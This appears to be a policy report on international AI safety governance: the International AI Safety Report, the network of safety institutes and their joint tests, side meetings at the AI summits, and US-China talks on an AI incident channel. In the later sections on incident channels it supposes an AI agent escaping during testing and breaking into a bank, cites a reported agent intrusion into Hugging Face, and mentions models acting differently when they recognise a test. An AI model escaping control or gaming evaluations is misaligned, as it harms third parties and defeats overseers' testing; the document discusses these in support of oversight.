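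The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence and disagreements and makes no policy recommendations. It covers malicious use, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and wider effects on society, such as those on jobs. Bengio's team added the short updates because a yearly report was falling behind the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a discussion of what companies do about risk, drawing on METR's comparison of frameworks and the study by Stelling and colleagues.

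There is some evidence that policymakers have used the report, but it is mostly indirect and does not prove that the report changed any government's decisions. The Seoul texts refer to the interim edition. A study of frontier AI policy commissioned by California's governor cited the first full report in 2025, and the state's legislators drew on that study for Senate Bill 53. The report also served as a starting point for a 2025 conference in Singapore, where researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, agreed on priorities for safety research.

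The report has become less prominent at the summits. The organisers in Paris gave it a back room, and the New Delhi Declaration does not mention it. The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second.

The summits probably contributed more to the scientific report than to the other two results. Bengio and his colleagues could have written a review without any government, as scientists often do, but they could hardly have recruited advisers from about 30 governments, including rivals, on their own. The summits also gave them a deadline and an audience, although later hosts were free to ignore the findings. The UN has since created its own scientific panel, so international scientific reviews of AI no longer depend on the summits.

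### The safety institutes and their network

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce on large AI models, which the government set up in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, before it had announced a summit. At Bletchley Park the taskforce became the institute, with a permanent mission to test frontier AI and study its risks. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute during her visit to Britain for the summit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

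Britain would probably have had some kind of testing body without the summit, because it was already paying for one. It is less clear whether the United States would have set up its institute. Biden's executive order gave the institute's parent federal agency a good deal of work on testing AI, so the agency would have needed specialists, but the summit gave Harris a reason to announce an institute that week. Japan and Singapore had institutes by the time of the Seoul summit, and South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November 2024.

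In Seoul, ten countries and the EU stated their intention to connect these bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul statement but were not separate founding members. Kenya, the network's only African member, had not been in the leaders' group in Seoul.

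The network's main work has been joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare their results:

- The first, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes before the San Francisco meeting, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Institutes tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in how each ran a test could change the score.
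- In the second, published in June 2025, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated graders that many developers rely on needed human checks.
- The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. Testers learned that they had to read the steps an agent had taken as well as its final answer, because an acceptable answer could follow from unsafe behaviour.

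These findings about how to test matter for the promises made in Seoul. If two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model, a threshold that depends on a score means little until they agree on the method. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it could not tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. A serious limit of the joint tests was that they used models that were already public. The American and British institutes alone ran the tests of unreleased models at the end of 2024.

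### New names, and China outside

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

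"Safety" has therefore disappeared from all three names. The British institute narrowed its subject but kept the tests most relevant to frontier AI. The American centre presents itself more as a partner to industry and a defender of national interests, and still signs testing agreements with developers. A dull technical name may help the network by allowing a US government that dislikes international safety work to remain a member.

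China has never been a member of the network of safety institutes. It has no single state institute like Britain's. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its debut in Paris and brings together universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies. The network grew out of the leaders' group in Seoul, which did not include China, and its members share information on weapons and cyber-attacks that the United States would be reluctant to send to China.

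This matters in practice because Chinese companies make some of the most widely used downloadable models, and the joint methods are of limited use if developers and testers in China use different ones. The network's members can still test those models from outside. The American centre examined DeepSeek's models in 2025 and judged them less secure than the American models it compared them with, but DeepSeek had little reason to accept that result from a rival government.

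The network of safety institutes is more clearly a result of the summits than the institutes themselves are. Britain and the United States would almost certainly have worked together anyway, given how closely their intelligence and defence agencies cooperate, but it is much harder to see what else would have brought Kenya, Singapore and the EU into the same network.

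## Bilateral meetings held around the summits

Leaders and ministers who travel to a summit usually do other business while they are there. A side meeting is held between two governments, or a government and a company, around a summit but outside its programme. It is easier to arrange than a separate visit, which might take months to plan, because both sides are already in town and their officials have prepared briefings. It also raises fewer expectations of a result, so half an hour of talks can end without an agreement and not be considered a failure.

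A host can meet many governments at a single summit. In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said she had met more than 20 digital ministers at Bletchley Park. She didn't list them or describe what they discussed. The register of ministers' meetings from her department, DSIT (2024), has no entry for her on either day of the summit, probably because it mainly covers companies and other outside organisations.

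Two-country business around the summits comes in roughly four kinds:

- a leaders' conversation, after which each government usually publishes its own short summary, called a readout
- an agreement between agencies, such as two safety institutes, which officials negotiate over weeks or months and may sign well before or after a summit
- an investment or supply deal, often involving companies, which governments like to announce while the press is in town
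- entry into another grouping, when a country uses the occasion to join a body with its own members and aims

| Occasion | Parties | Kind | Stated result | AI safety in the public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Rishi Sunak with Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, Giorgia Meloni and António Guterres | Conversations | General promises to work together | Yes in the British readouts; less in the others |
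| Bletchley Park | South Korea with six countries and the EU | Ministers' conversations | Promises of policy cooperation | Partly; Korea argued for minimal regulation |
| Between Bletchley Park and Seoul | Britain with the United States, France, Singapore and Canada | Agency agreements and partnerships | Joint work on testing and research | Yes |
| Paris | France and the United Arab Emirates | Investment deal | A data centre campus worth €30–50 billion | No |
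| Paris | JD Vance and Narendra Modi | Conversation | None; they discussed American nuclear technology | No |
| Paris | Emmanuel Macron and Modi | Conversation and joint statement | A roadmap on AI; plans for small nuclear reactors | In general terms |
| New Delhi | India and the United States | Entry into a grouping | India joined Pax Silica | No |
| New Delhi | India and Brazil | Supply agreement | Cooperation on critical minerals | No |

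### Sunak's conversations at Bletchley Park

Sunak received Vice President Harris in Downing Street on 1 November 2023, the day before they both went to Bletchley Park. The two governments' readouts differ sharply in emphasis. The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) begins with frontier AI and says Sunak welcomed the new American safety institute, which would work closely with the British one. It then covers the war in Gaza and support for Ukraine. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023) is mostly about Gaza, followed by Ukraine. It mentions AI only in the last sentence, on making sure that the "rules of the road" for the technology reflect democratic values, and doesn't mention either institute.

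The British and Italian governments also gave different accounts of Sunak's meeting with Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, on 2 November. The UK government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023) starts with the risks and opportunities of AI and ends with illegal migration. The Italian government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023) puts the Middle East and migration first, leaves out Ukraine, and mentions AI only as a theme of Italy's upcoming G7 presidency.

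All four accounts may be accurate. Sunak was hosting an AI summit and wanted people to hear about AI, while Harris and Meloni had other audiences to think about less than four weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel. But a readout contains only what the government publishing it wants known, and usually nothing that would embarrass the other side. It may omit AI safety even though the leaders discussed it, or put it first even though they discussed it only briefly.

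This report has only British accounts of two further meetings that day. Sunak and von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, discussed the need to understand frontier AI better, and Sunak welcomed the EU's support for the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023). They also agreed to work together on the Middle East and Ukraine.

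The meeting with Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was more clearly connected to later work. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), Sunak looked forward to recommendations from the UN's new advisory body on AI. He expected them to draw on the discussions at Bletchley Park and the scientific report that governments had just commissioned. Even so, none of the four British readouts contains a new commitment on AI, and all four also cover Gaza and Ukraine.

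The leaders of Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined the second day by video, according to press pool reports collected by The American Presidency Project (2023), so Sunak could not meet them in person. Leaders can give speeches by video, but they can't easily speak privately with one another.

South Korea sent its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and his ministry's account shows that governments also use summits for other business. *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), from the Ministry of Science and ICT, lists meetings with the EU, Britain, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, as well as the UN and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. The Koreans said they favoured minimal regulation so that rules would not hold back the industry, and they reviewed cooperation on science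 and technology with each partner. They also asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, which Saudi Arabia won later that month.

Korea was to co-host the next summit, and the ministry says that many countries asked it for meetings once the event was past its midpoint. Side meetings like these bear directly on AI governance, because governments can tell the next host what they want on the agenda long before anyone drafts a declaration.

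### Harris's speech in London

Harris also used the trip to present an American view of AI safety that was wider than the summit's. On 1 November, during the first day's discussions at Bletchley Park, she gave a 16-minute speech at the US embassy in London. The White House published the full text as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

She accepted that AI could help people carry out huge cyber-attacks or make biological weapons, and that these threats demanded global action. But she argued that other harms were already happening and could feel just as "existential" to the people affected. Her examples were an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. She added that a flood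 of false information could threaten democracy. She said AI safety therefore had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from dangers to humanity as a whole to those facing individuals and communities.

Britain had kept most of these subjects off the main agenda. The difference was smaller in practice than in the publicity, since the summit also had a round table on the risks of integrating AI into society. The British readout of Sunak's meeting with Harris that afternoon also lists bias and disinformation among the risks of frontier AI, while the readouts of his talks with von der Leyen and Meloni mention neither. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, told members of Parliament a week later that he regarded bias and misinformation as part of safety (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

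Harris's best-known announcement in the speech was the American safety institute. She also said that 30 countries had joined a US-led commitment on the responsible use of military AI, a subject the Bletchley Declaration left out, and that ten philanthropic foundations had pledged an initial $200 million to work on AI in the public interest. She called companies' voluntary promises to the White House a first step and asked Congress for legislation.

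Some of this would have annoyed a host who wanted attention on his own event, but it also helped Sunak. A summit on testing frontier AI looked much more serious once the United States had its own institute to do the testing. Harris could have announced the institute in Washington, but announcing it in London that week gave the two governments an obvious next task.

### What is known about China's meetings

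The state news agency Xinhua reported that the Chinese delegation at Bletchley Park would hold bilateral talks with "relevant countries", but did not name them (CGTN, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, 2023). The Korean ministry's list does not include China. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session (Henshall, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, 2023), but that does not show that they negotiated.

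Even China's part in the official programme was unclear for a time. Many people believed China had taken part only on the first day, since Wu was not in the second day's group photograph or among the "like-minded" participants on Britain's list. The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry then announced he had attended a ministers' meeting on the second day.

Clifford confirmed this to the parliamentary committee. On the second day, Sunak chaired a track on security for like-minded countries only, and Donelan chaired another to which ministers from all 28 countries were invited. He said China took part fully in Donelan's track and supported the scientific report. He denied that China had refused to join the agreement on testing, saying Britain had decided early on not to offer it because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, Western ones did not serve customers in China,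 and the tests would be intrusive.

Clifford also said he had worked a lot with the Chinese government during the summer's preparations. There is no readout of that work, but it probably did more to get China to endorse the declaration than any conversation at the summit.

Britain and China later held a separate dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. No summit was going on, and the officials had travelled for this meeting alone. The head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry and the director for international science and technology at the British Foreign Office led the talks. According to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides agreed to keep in touch on global governance, carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact and help developing countries build their capacity. They also supported "safe"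 development of AI, but the Chinese account does not mention frontier models or testing.

### Seoul and the partnerships between institutes

Leaders had few chances for side meetings at the Seoul summit because their session was online. Britain and Korea's main bilateral work was running the summit together. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the leaders' session, and Donelan and Lee co-hosted the ministers in person the next day, as the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* had announced.

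The more important agreements were made between safety institutes before the Seoul summit. UK AISI, the British institute, announced a collaboration with Inria, France's national institute for digital research, on 29 February 2024 and a partnership with its American counterpart on 2 April, according to its news pages. Its *Fourth progress report*, published just before the summit, added a partnership with Canada's institute. In a UK government statement during the week of the summit, a minister told Parliament that there was also a partnership with Singapore.

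The leaders then adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, and all four of Britain's partners endorsed it. Because the two-country arrangements came first, officials had evidence that several governments accepted this kind of cooperation before they asked 11 leaders to support it.

### One agreement from Bletchley Park to 2026

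The memorandum between the British and American institutes is the best example for tracing a summit promise over several years. When both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, they also said they intended to work together. Less than two weeks after the summit, Donelan travelled to the United States, where, according to DSIT's register, she met American counterparts and large technology companies. She and Raimondo signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024.

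Both governments traced the agreement to the summit. The US Department of Commerce said the agreement followed through on commitments made there, and Donelan used nearly the same phrase in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The dates and the subject fit this account, although officials like to present new agreements as the result of old promises.

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the institutes meant to do:

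- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- work together on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information, within the limits of national law and of contracts

The memorandum uses the verb "intend" throughout, so it reads more like a work plan than a set of obligations. It also refers to contracts, which matter because an institute tests an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer, and that agreement may restrict what the institute can pass on, even to an ally. The British institute promised in a news item that the two institutes would "share model access", but the official summary does not list access among the activities. Each institute had to get it from the companies. Clifford told the parliamentary committee that Britain's early agreements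 with developers included "logging-free access", which meant that companies would not use the testers' questions in future models.

The two institutes ran the promised test of a public model with Singapore's institute in October and November 2024, using Llama 3.1 405B. Experts from the three institutes met every week to compare their work. The testers wanted to learn how to run a test together. According to NIST, the American institute's parent agency, they knew they would learn little from the scores on some of the standard questions because models already did so well on them.

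In two other exercises, the institutes went beyond the memorandum's minimum by examining models before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the first, on a model that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes called it a joint evaluation, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) points out that they ran "separate but complementary tests" in parallel. In December they published a similar exercise on OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. NIST (2024) presents the British methods and results for software in separate chapters.

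In parallel testing, two teams with different methods may notice different dangers, and neither has to hand over secrets about weapons or its own techniques. But parallel testing falls some way short of the shared approach envisaged in the memorandum, and it makes it harder to tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the testers.

The cooperation continued after both countries changed government and both institutes changed their names. Around July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could carry out cyber-attacks. UK AISI reported that the model trailed the leading American ones. Separately, the two governments announced a partnership between their military AI offices in September 2026 to work on protecting critical infrastructure and on systems that their forces can use together, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US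 AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026).

Access to unreleased models was the weak point. At some stage the Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release. It has since reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the American centre had meanwhile expanded its own testing, making new agreements with those three companies and renegotiating earlier ones to fit the administration's policy.

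Nothing in the published summary of the memorandum would have stopped the American government from making that request, and no British law compels developers to share models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the British institute highly effective but notes that it relies on the companies' goodwill. The two institutes still work together, but Britain's most valuable role, testing American models before their public release, also depends on the American government not objecting.

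### Paris: energy, tariffs and data centres

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the best-known side meetings had little to do with safety. Four days before the opening, Macron and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, agreed on an AI campus in France, with a very large data centre and investment of €30–50 billion. The deal was part of the roughly €110 billion in private investment that Macron promoted during the summit.

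Vance had three notable meetings on 11 February, the day of his speech attacking excessive regulation. Over coffee, he and Modi discussed how American nuclear technology could help India diversify its energy supply. Trade was the urgent subject of his talk with von der Leyen, because President Trump had ordered tariffs of 25% on steel and aluminium the day before. Ukraine and the Middle East were on the agenda for his lunch with Macron. The United States refused to sign the summit's statement that day, and these leaders may well have discussed the refusal privately.

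Macron and Modi said more about AI. After co-chairing the summit, they travelled to Marseille, and their governments published a joint statement on 12 February. It included plans to cooperate on small nuclear reactors and a French–Indian roadmap on AI, with general language about safe and trustworthy systems. This was useful preparation for India, the next host, but the roadmap set up nothing like the joint testing between Britain and the United States.

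Energy came up so often partly because data centres need a great deal of electricity. A government that wants to attract AI companies has to think about power supply, and France has plenty of nuclear power to offer. These conversations were about how to build more AI.

### New Delhi: state visits and Pax Silica

Modi met many of the visiting leaders in February 2026, and for several of them the summit was part of a longer trip. Macron met him in Mumbai on 17 February, two days before the leaders' plenary session, to discuss defence, industry and innovation. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil combined the summit with a state visit. On 21 February India and Brazil signed an agreement to cooperate on critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics, batteries and magnets.

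India also joined Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, on 20 February. It had not been among the first members in December 2025. Jacob Helberg of the State Department, who led the initiative, was in New Delhi with the American delegation. The US government brought the summit's host into this smaller economic grouping on the same day that Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in his speech. Pax Silica deals with who can obtain chips and minerals and from whom, and has no role in testing frontier models.

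### Do side meetings help or distract?

These meetings may turn general texts into working arrangements. Dozens of governments can agree that testing matters, but two institutes have to decide which model to test, with which questions and on what terms. The British–American memorandum best supports this reading. The partnership with Canada also fits it, as does, to a lesser extent, Sunak's conversation with Guterres. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expected something similar in 2023, when he told Henshall that the summits could complement the G7 and bilateral talks and that it was good to have "multiple irons in the fire".

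The other reading is that side meetings draw effort towards trade and investment. Korea's campaign for the World Expo is a small example from the summit most devoted to safety. The Emirati campus, the talks on nuclear power, the minerals agreement and Pax Silica are larger ones. Leaders have limited time, and a promised data centre is easier to explain to voters than a method for testing chatbots.

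A list of deals isn't enough to support the second reading, however, because the people who negotiate over minerals are rarely the ones who test models. Vance's coffee with Modi, for example, didn't interrupt safety researchers' work. Governments' choice of delegates is better evidence of a shift. The United States left its safety institute's staff at home for the Paris summit and sent officials mainly interested in exports to New Delhi. An institute can't make much progress in informal talks if its staff aren't there. Most of Sunak's conversations fit neither reading, since he and his guests mainly needed to discuss two wars.

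The working arrangements also depended less on the summit venues than it might seem. Officials negotiated the British–American memorandum over the five months after Bletchley Park, and more recent agreements have not coincided with a summit. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) announced a memorandum that the two countries signed between their institutes in May 2026. Digital Watch's *United Kingdom and Australia tighten alliance on AI security risks* describes it as covering information on frontier AI, testing practices and research. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership and said they would explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

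Bletchley Park probably started this kind of cooperation, and close allies can now continue it without summits, through embassies, shared intelligence and direct contact between officials. Summits are more useful for contact between governments that lack these channels, above all with China, but the public record contains the least about those side meetings.

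## Direct talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI directly, outside the summits. Their governments agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, met once in 2024, and resumed the talks in September 2026 after a gap of more than two years. These talks matter for AI safety because companies from the two countries build nearly all of the most capable models. They also matter because China was absent from the leaders' sessions at Bletchley Park and in Seoul and has never belonged to the network of safety institutes.

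### One meeting in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*.

American and Chinese officials held their first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. It had taken six months to arrange. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained that China was misusing AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides published no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting, which never took place.

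Biden and Xi themselves got a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024. They agreed on one limit to the use of AI, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment did not cover AI systems that detect missile launches or advise commanders, and it gave neither country a way to verify the other's compliance. Neither government had shown any wish to hand the final decision to a machine, so they probably gave up nothing by agreeing.

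Biden left office two months later, and tariffs dominated relations between the two countries in 2025. Unofficial contacts continued. In October 2025 the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, brought together participants from both countries to discuss the digital economy. They agreed in a consensus document (NCUSCR, 2025) that AI poses systemic risks that no single country can address alone. They could write this more easily than officials could, because they were not committing their governments to anything.

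### The return to official talks

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos had given Washington a new reason to talk. Many people in government and industry regarded the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into banks, health systems and government databases. An American official said the two countries should set up a channel of communication, but that its form and how formal it would be were still undecided.

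AI was not prominent in the public results. Neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the two countries' rivalry over technology (CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). On 19 May, a few days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

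The talks began four months later as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a short report, mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, outside those consultations.

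Neither side published an agenda for the AI part of the talks, but Bessent gave some idea of what the Americans wanted. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported that he described a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline and hoped for a common view of major risks such as AI agents that escape human control. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the Americans also proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

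### What the two governments announced in Washington

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, and both included AI. The table compares the American text, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the seventh of the eight points in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
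|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |

The passages differ little apart from the name of the technology, so officials had probably agreed on most of the wording.

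Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term. The Chinese list doesn't include this agreement, and the English version from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence". Xi may have accepted the American use of the term without adopting it himself.

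The wording could matter if the two sides ever write detailed rules. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at almost everything, while Trump uses the term for AI in general. Under the researchers' definition, an "SI incident" would exclude an accident with a less capable model. Officials can easily solve this by agreeing on a definition, but they shouldn't assume the two texts already contain one.

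Each government also presented the agreement as consistent with its wider policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had rejected global governance in New Delhi, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Just after China had founded WAICO, its own international organisation for AI, a foreign journalist in Beijing asked whether the deal reflected the American preference for narrow safety arrangements. Guo replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He did not say whether a two-country arrangement could serve as a framework for other countries.

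According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This arrangement is separate from the AI channel, though officers might well use it if an AI-controlled drone or ship caused an incident.

### Did the November exchange take place?

In a speech on 10 November, nine days before the next leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) interpreted this as consultations during the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

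Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese readout doesn't mention a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange on testing or the opening of the incident channel.

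Bessent described a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told the broadcaster CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how far, because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of "major" actions and operations. Only a rule for every decision would affect most weapons that may have to fire within seconds, such as air defences.

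The Chinese readout includes only a general remark by Xi about human control and does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither the Chinese readout nor the report of Bessent's interview contains the phrase "minimum guardrails".

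The silence about the promised exchange has two plausible explanations. The leaders' hour-long conversation may have been the exchange, since Yonhap had interpreted the American text in September as referring to their next meeting. Or officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, as they often do around a summit, and published nothing. Five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the dialogue only as scheduled for November. The public record therefore confirms that the leaders talked about AI, but not that the dialogue held a working session.

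Specialists had modest hopes for this round. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, hoped the November talks would make the dialogue regular and give the two countries a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible. The published results of Shenzhen are disappointing compared with those hopes. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

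### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn another about a dangerous event or ask what is happening. People have compared the US-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its main purpose is to stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a deeply mistrustful government could easily take a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

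Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese bank. The bank sees only an intrusion from the United States. The channel can help only if the company tells its own government, an American official recognises that Beijing should hear about the event, and a Chinese official answers, believes the message and passes it to whoever is defending the bank. Tsinghua CISS cites a reported case of a similar escape, in which an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

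The two governments first need a shared definition of an incident, which neither the American nor the Chinese text gives. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for designing the channel, proposes limiting it to shared risks, including misuse by criminals or terrorists, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Attacks that one side blames on the other's government would go through other channels. This is sensible, since neither government would use the channel to admit to spying. But in the first hours of an incident, when officials most need to talk, they may not know whether it was an attack or an accident. A workable definition would have to let them call before they know the cause.

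They also need named contacts who are available at any hour and can reach technical experts. Bessent and He lead the talks, but a Treasury secretary is an odd choice of contact for an emergency involving a runaway program. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or offices that could contribute, including the centre that tests models and the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of this kind of diplomacy. It describes a similar problem in China. Neither government has publicly named a contact point.

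A duty to notify is harder to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted one in 1971, when they promised to tell each other immediately about certain accidents with nuclear weapons. The September texts create a channel but don't oblige either government to use it. The design recommendations would also keep notification voluntary, on the grounds that the channel should only carry information, not impose enforceable commitments. That would make agreement easier, but a government might stay silent about an embarrassing accident.

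A duty to answer calls would be almost as useful. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The recommendations would reduce the risk of a refused call by having officials use the channel for regular, routine exchanges, so that they know each other before a crisis.

Finally, both sides need to protect secrets. A useful warning about an escaped agent might reveal how a company's model works, which software flaw the agent used or how an intelligence service noticed it. Neither government has published rules on what a message may contain or how the other side may use it. Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which each side gives limited information and discusses incidents that are already public. This seems a realistic start, though a warning limited to public information would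 rarely arrive in time to help.

The two governments have publicly agreed on little more than that there should be a channel. Neither government's published text includes any of the five requirements. Officials may have settled some of them privately, and there can be good reasons not to publish a telephone number. But on 10 November Bessent was still describing only an agreement to establish the channel.

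### Can two countries settle what a summit can't?

One argument for direct talks is that American and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI computing power, so a safety measure that both governments enforced would cover most frontier AI. If the two don't agree, the other 190 or so governments can do little about it. Two governments also have fewer competing interests to reconcile than 90 do. Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, argues in China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) that the two countries could provide "dual-engine" leadership for global AI governance.

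The two countries also share technical problems. Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control, build secure test environments and examine models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Officials could share such methods without agreeing to slow down or to inspect each other's laboratories. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued that recent incidents with rogue AI systems made a serious conversation about loss of control urgent, despite the lack of trust.

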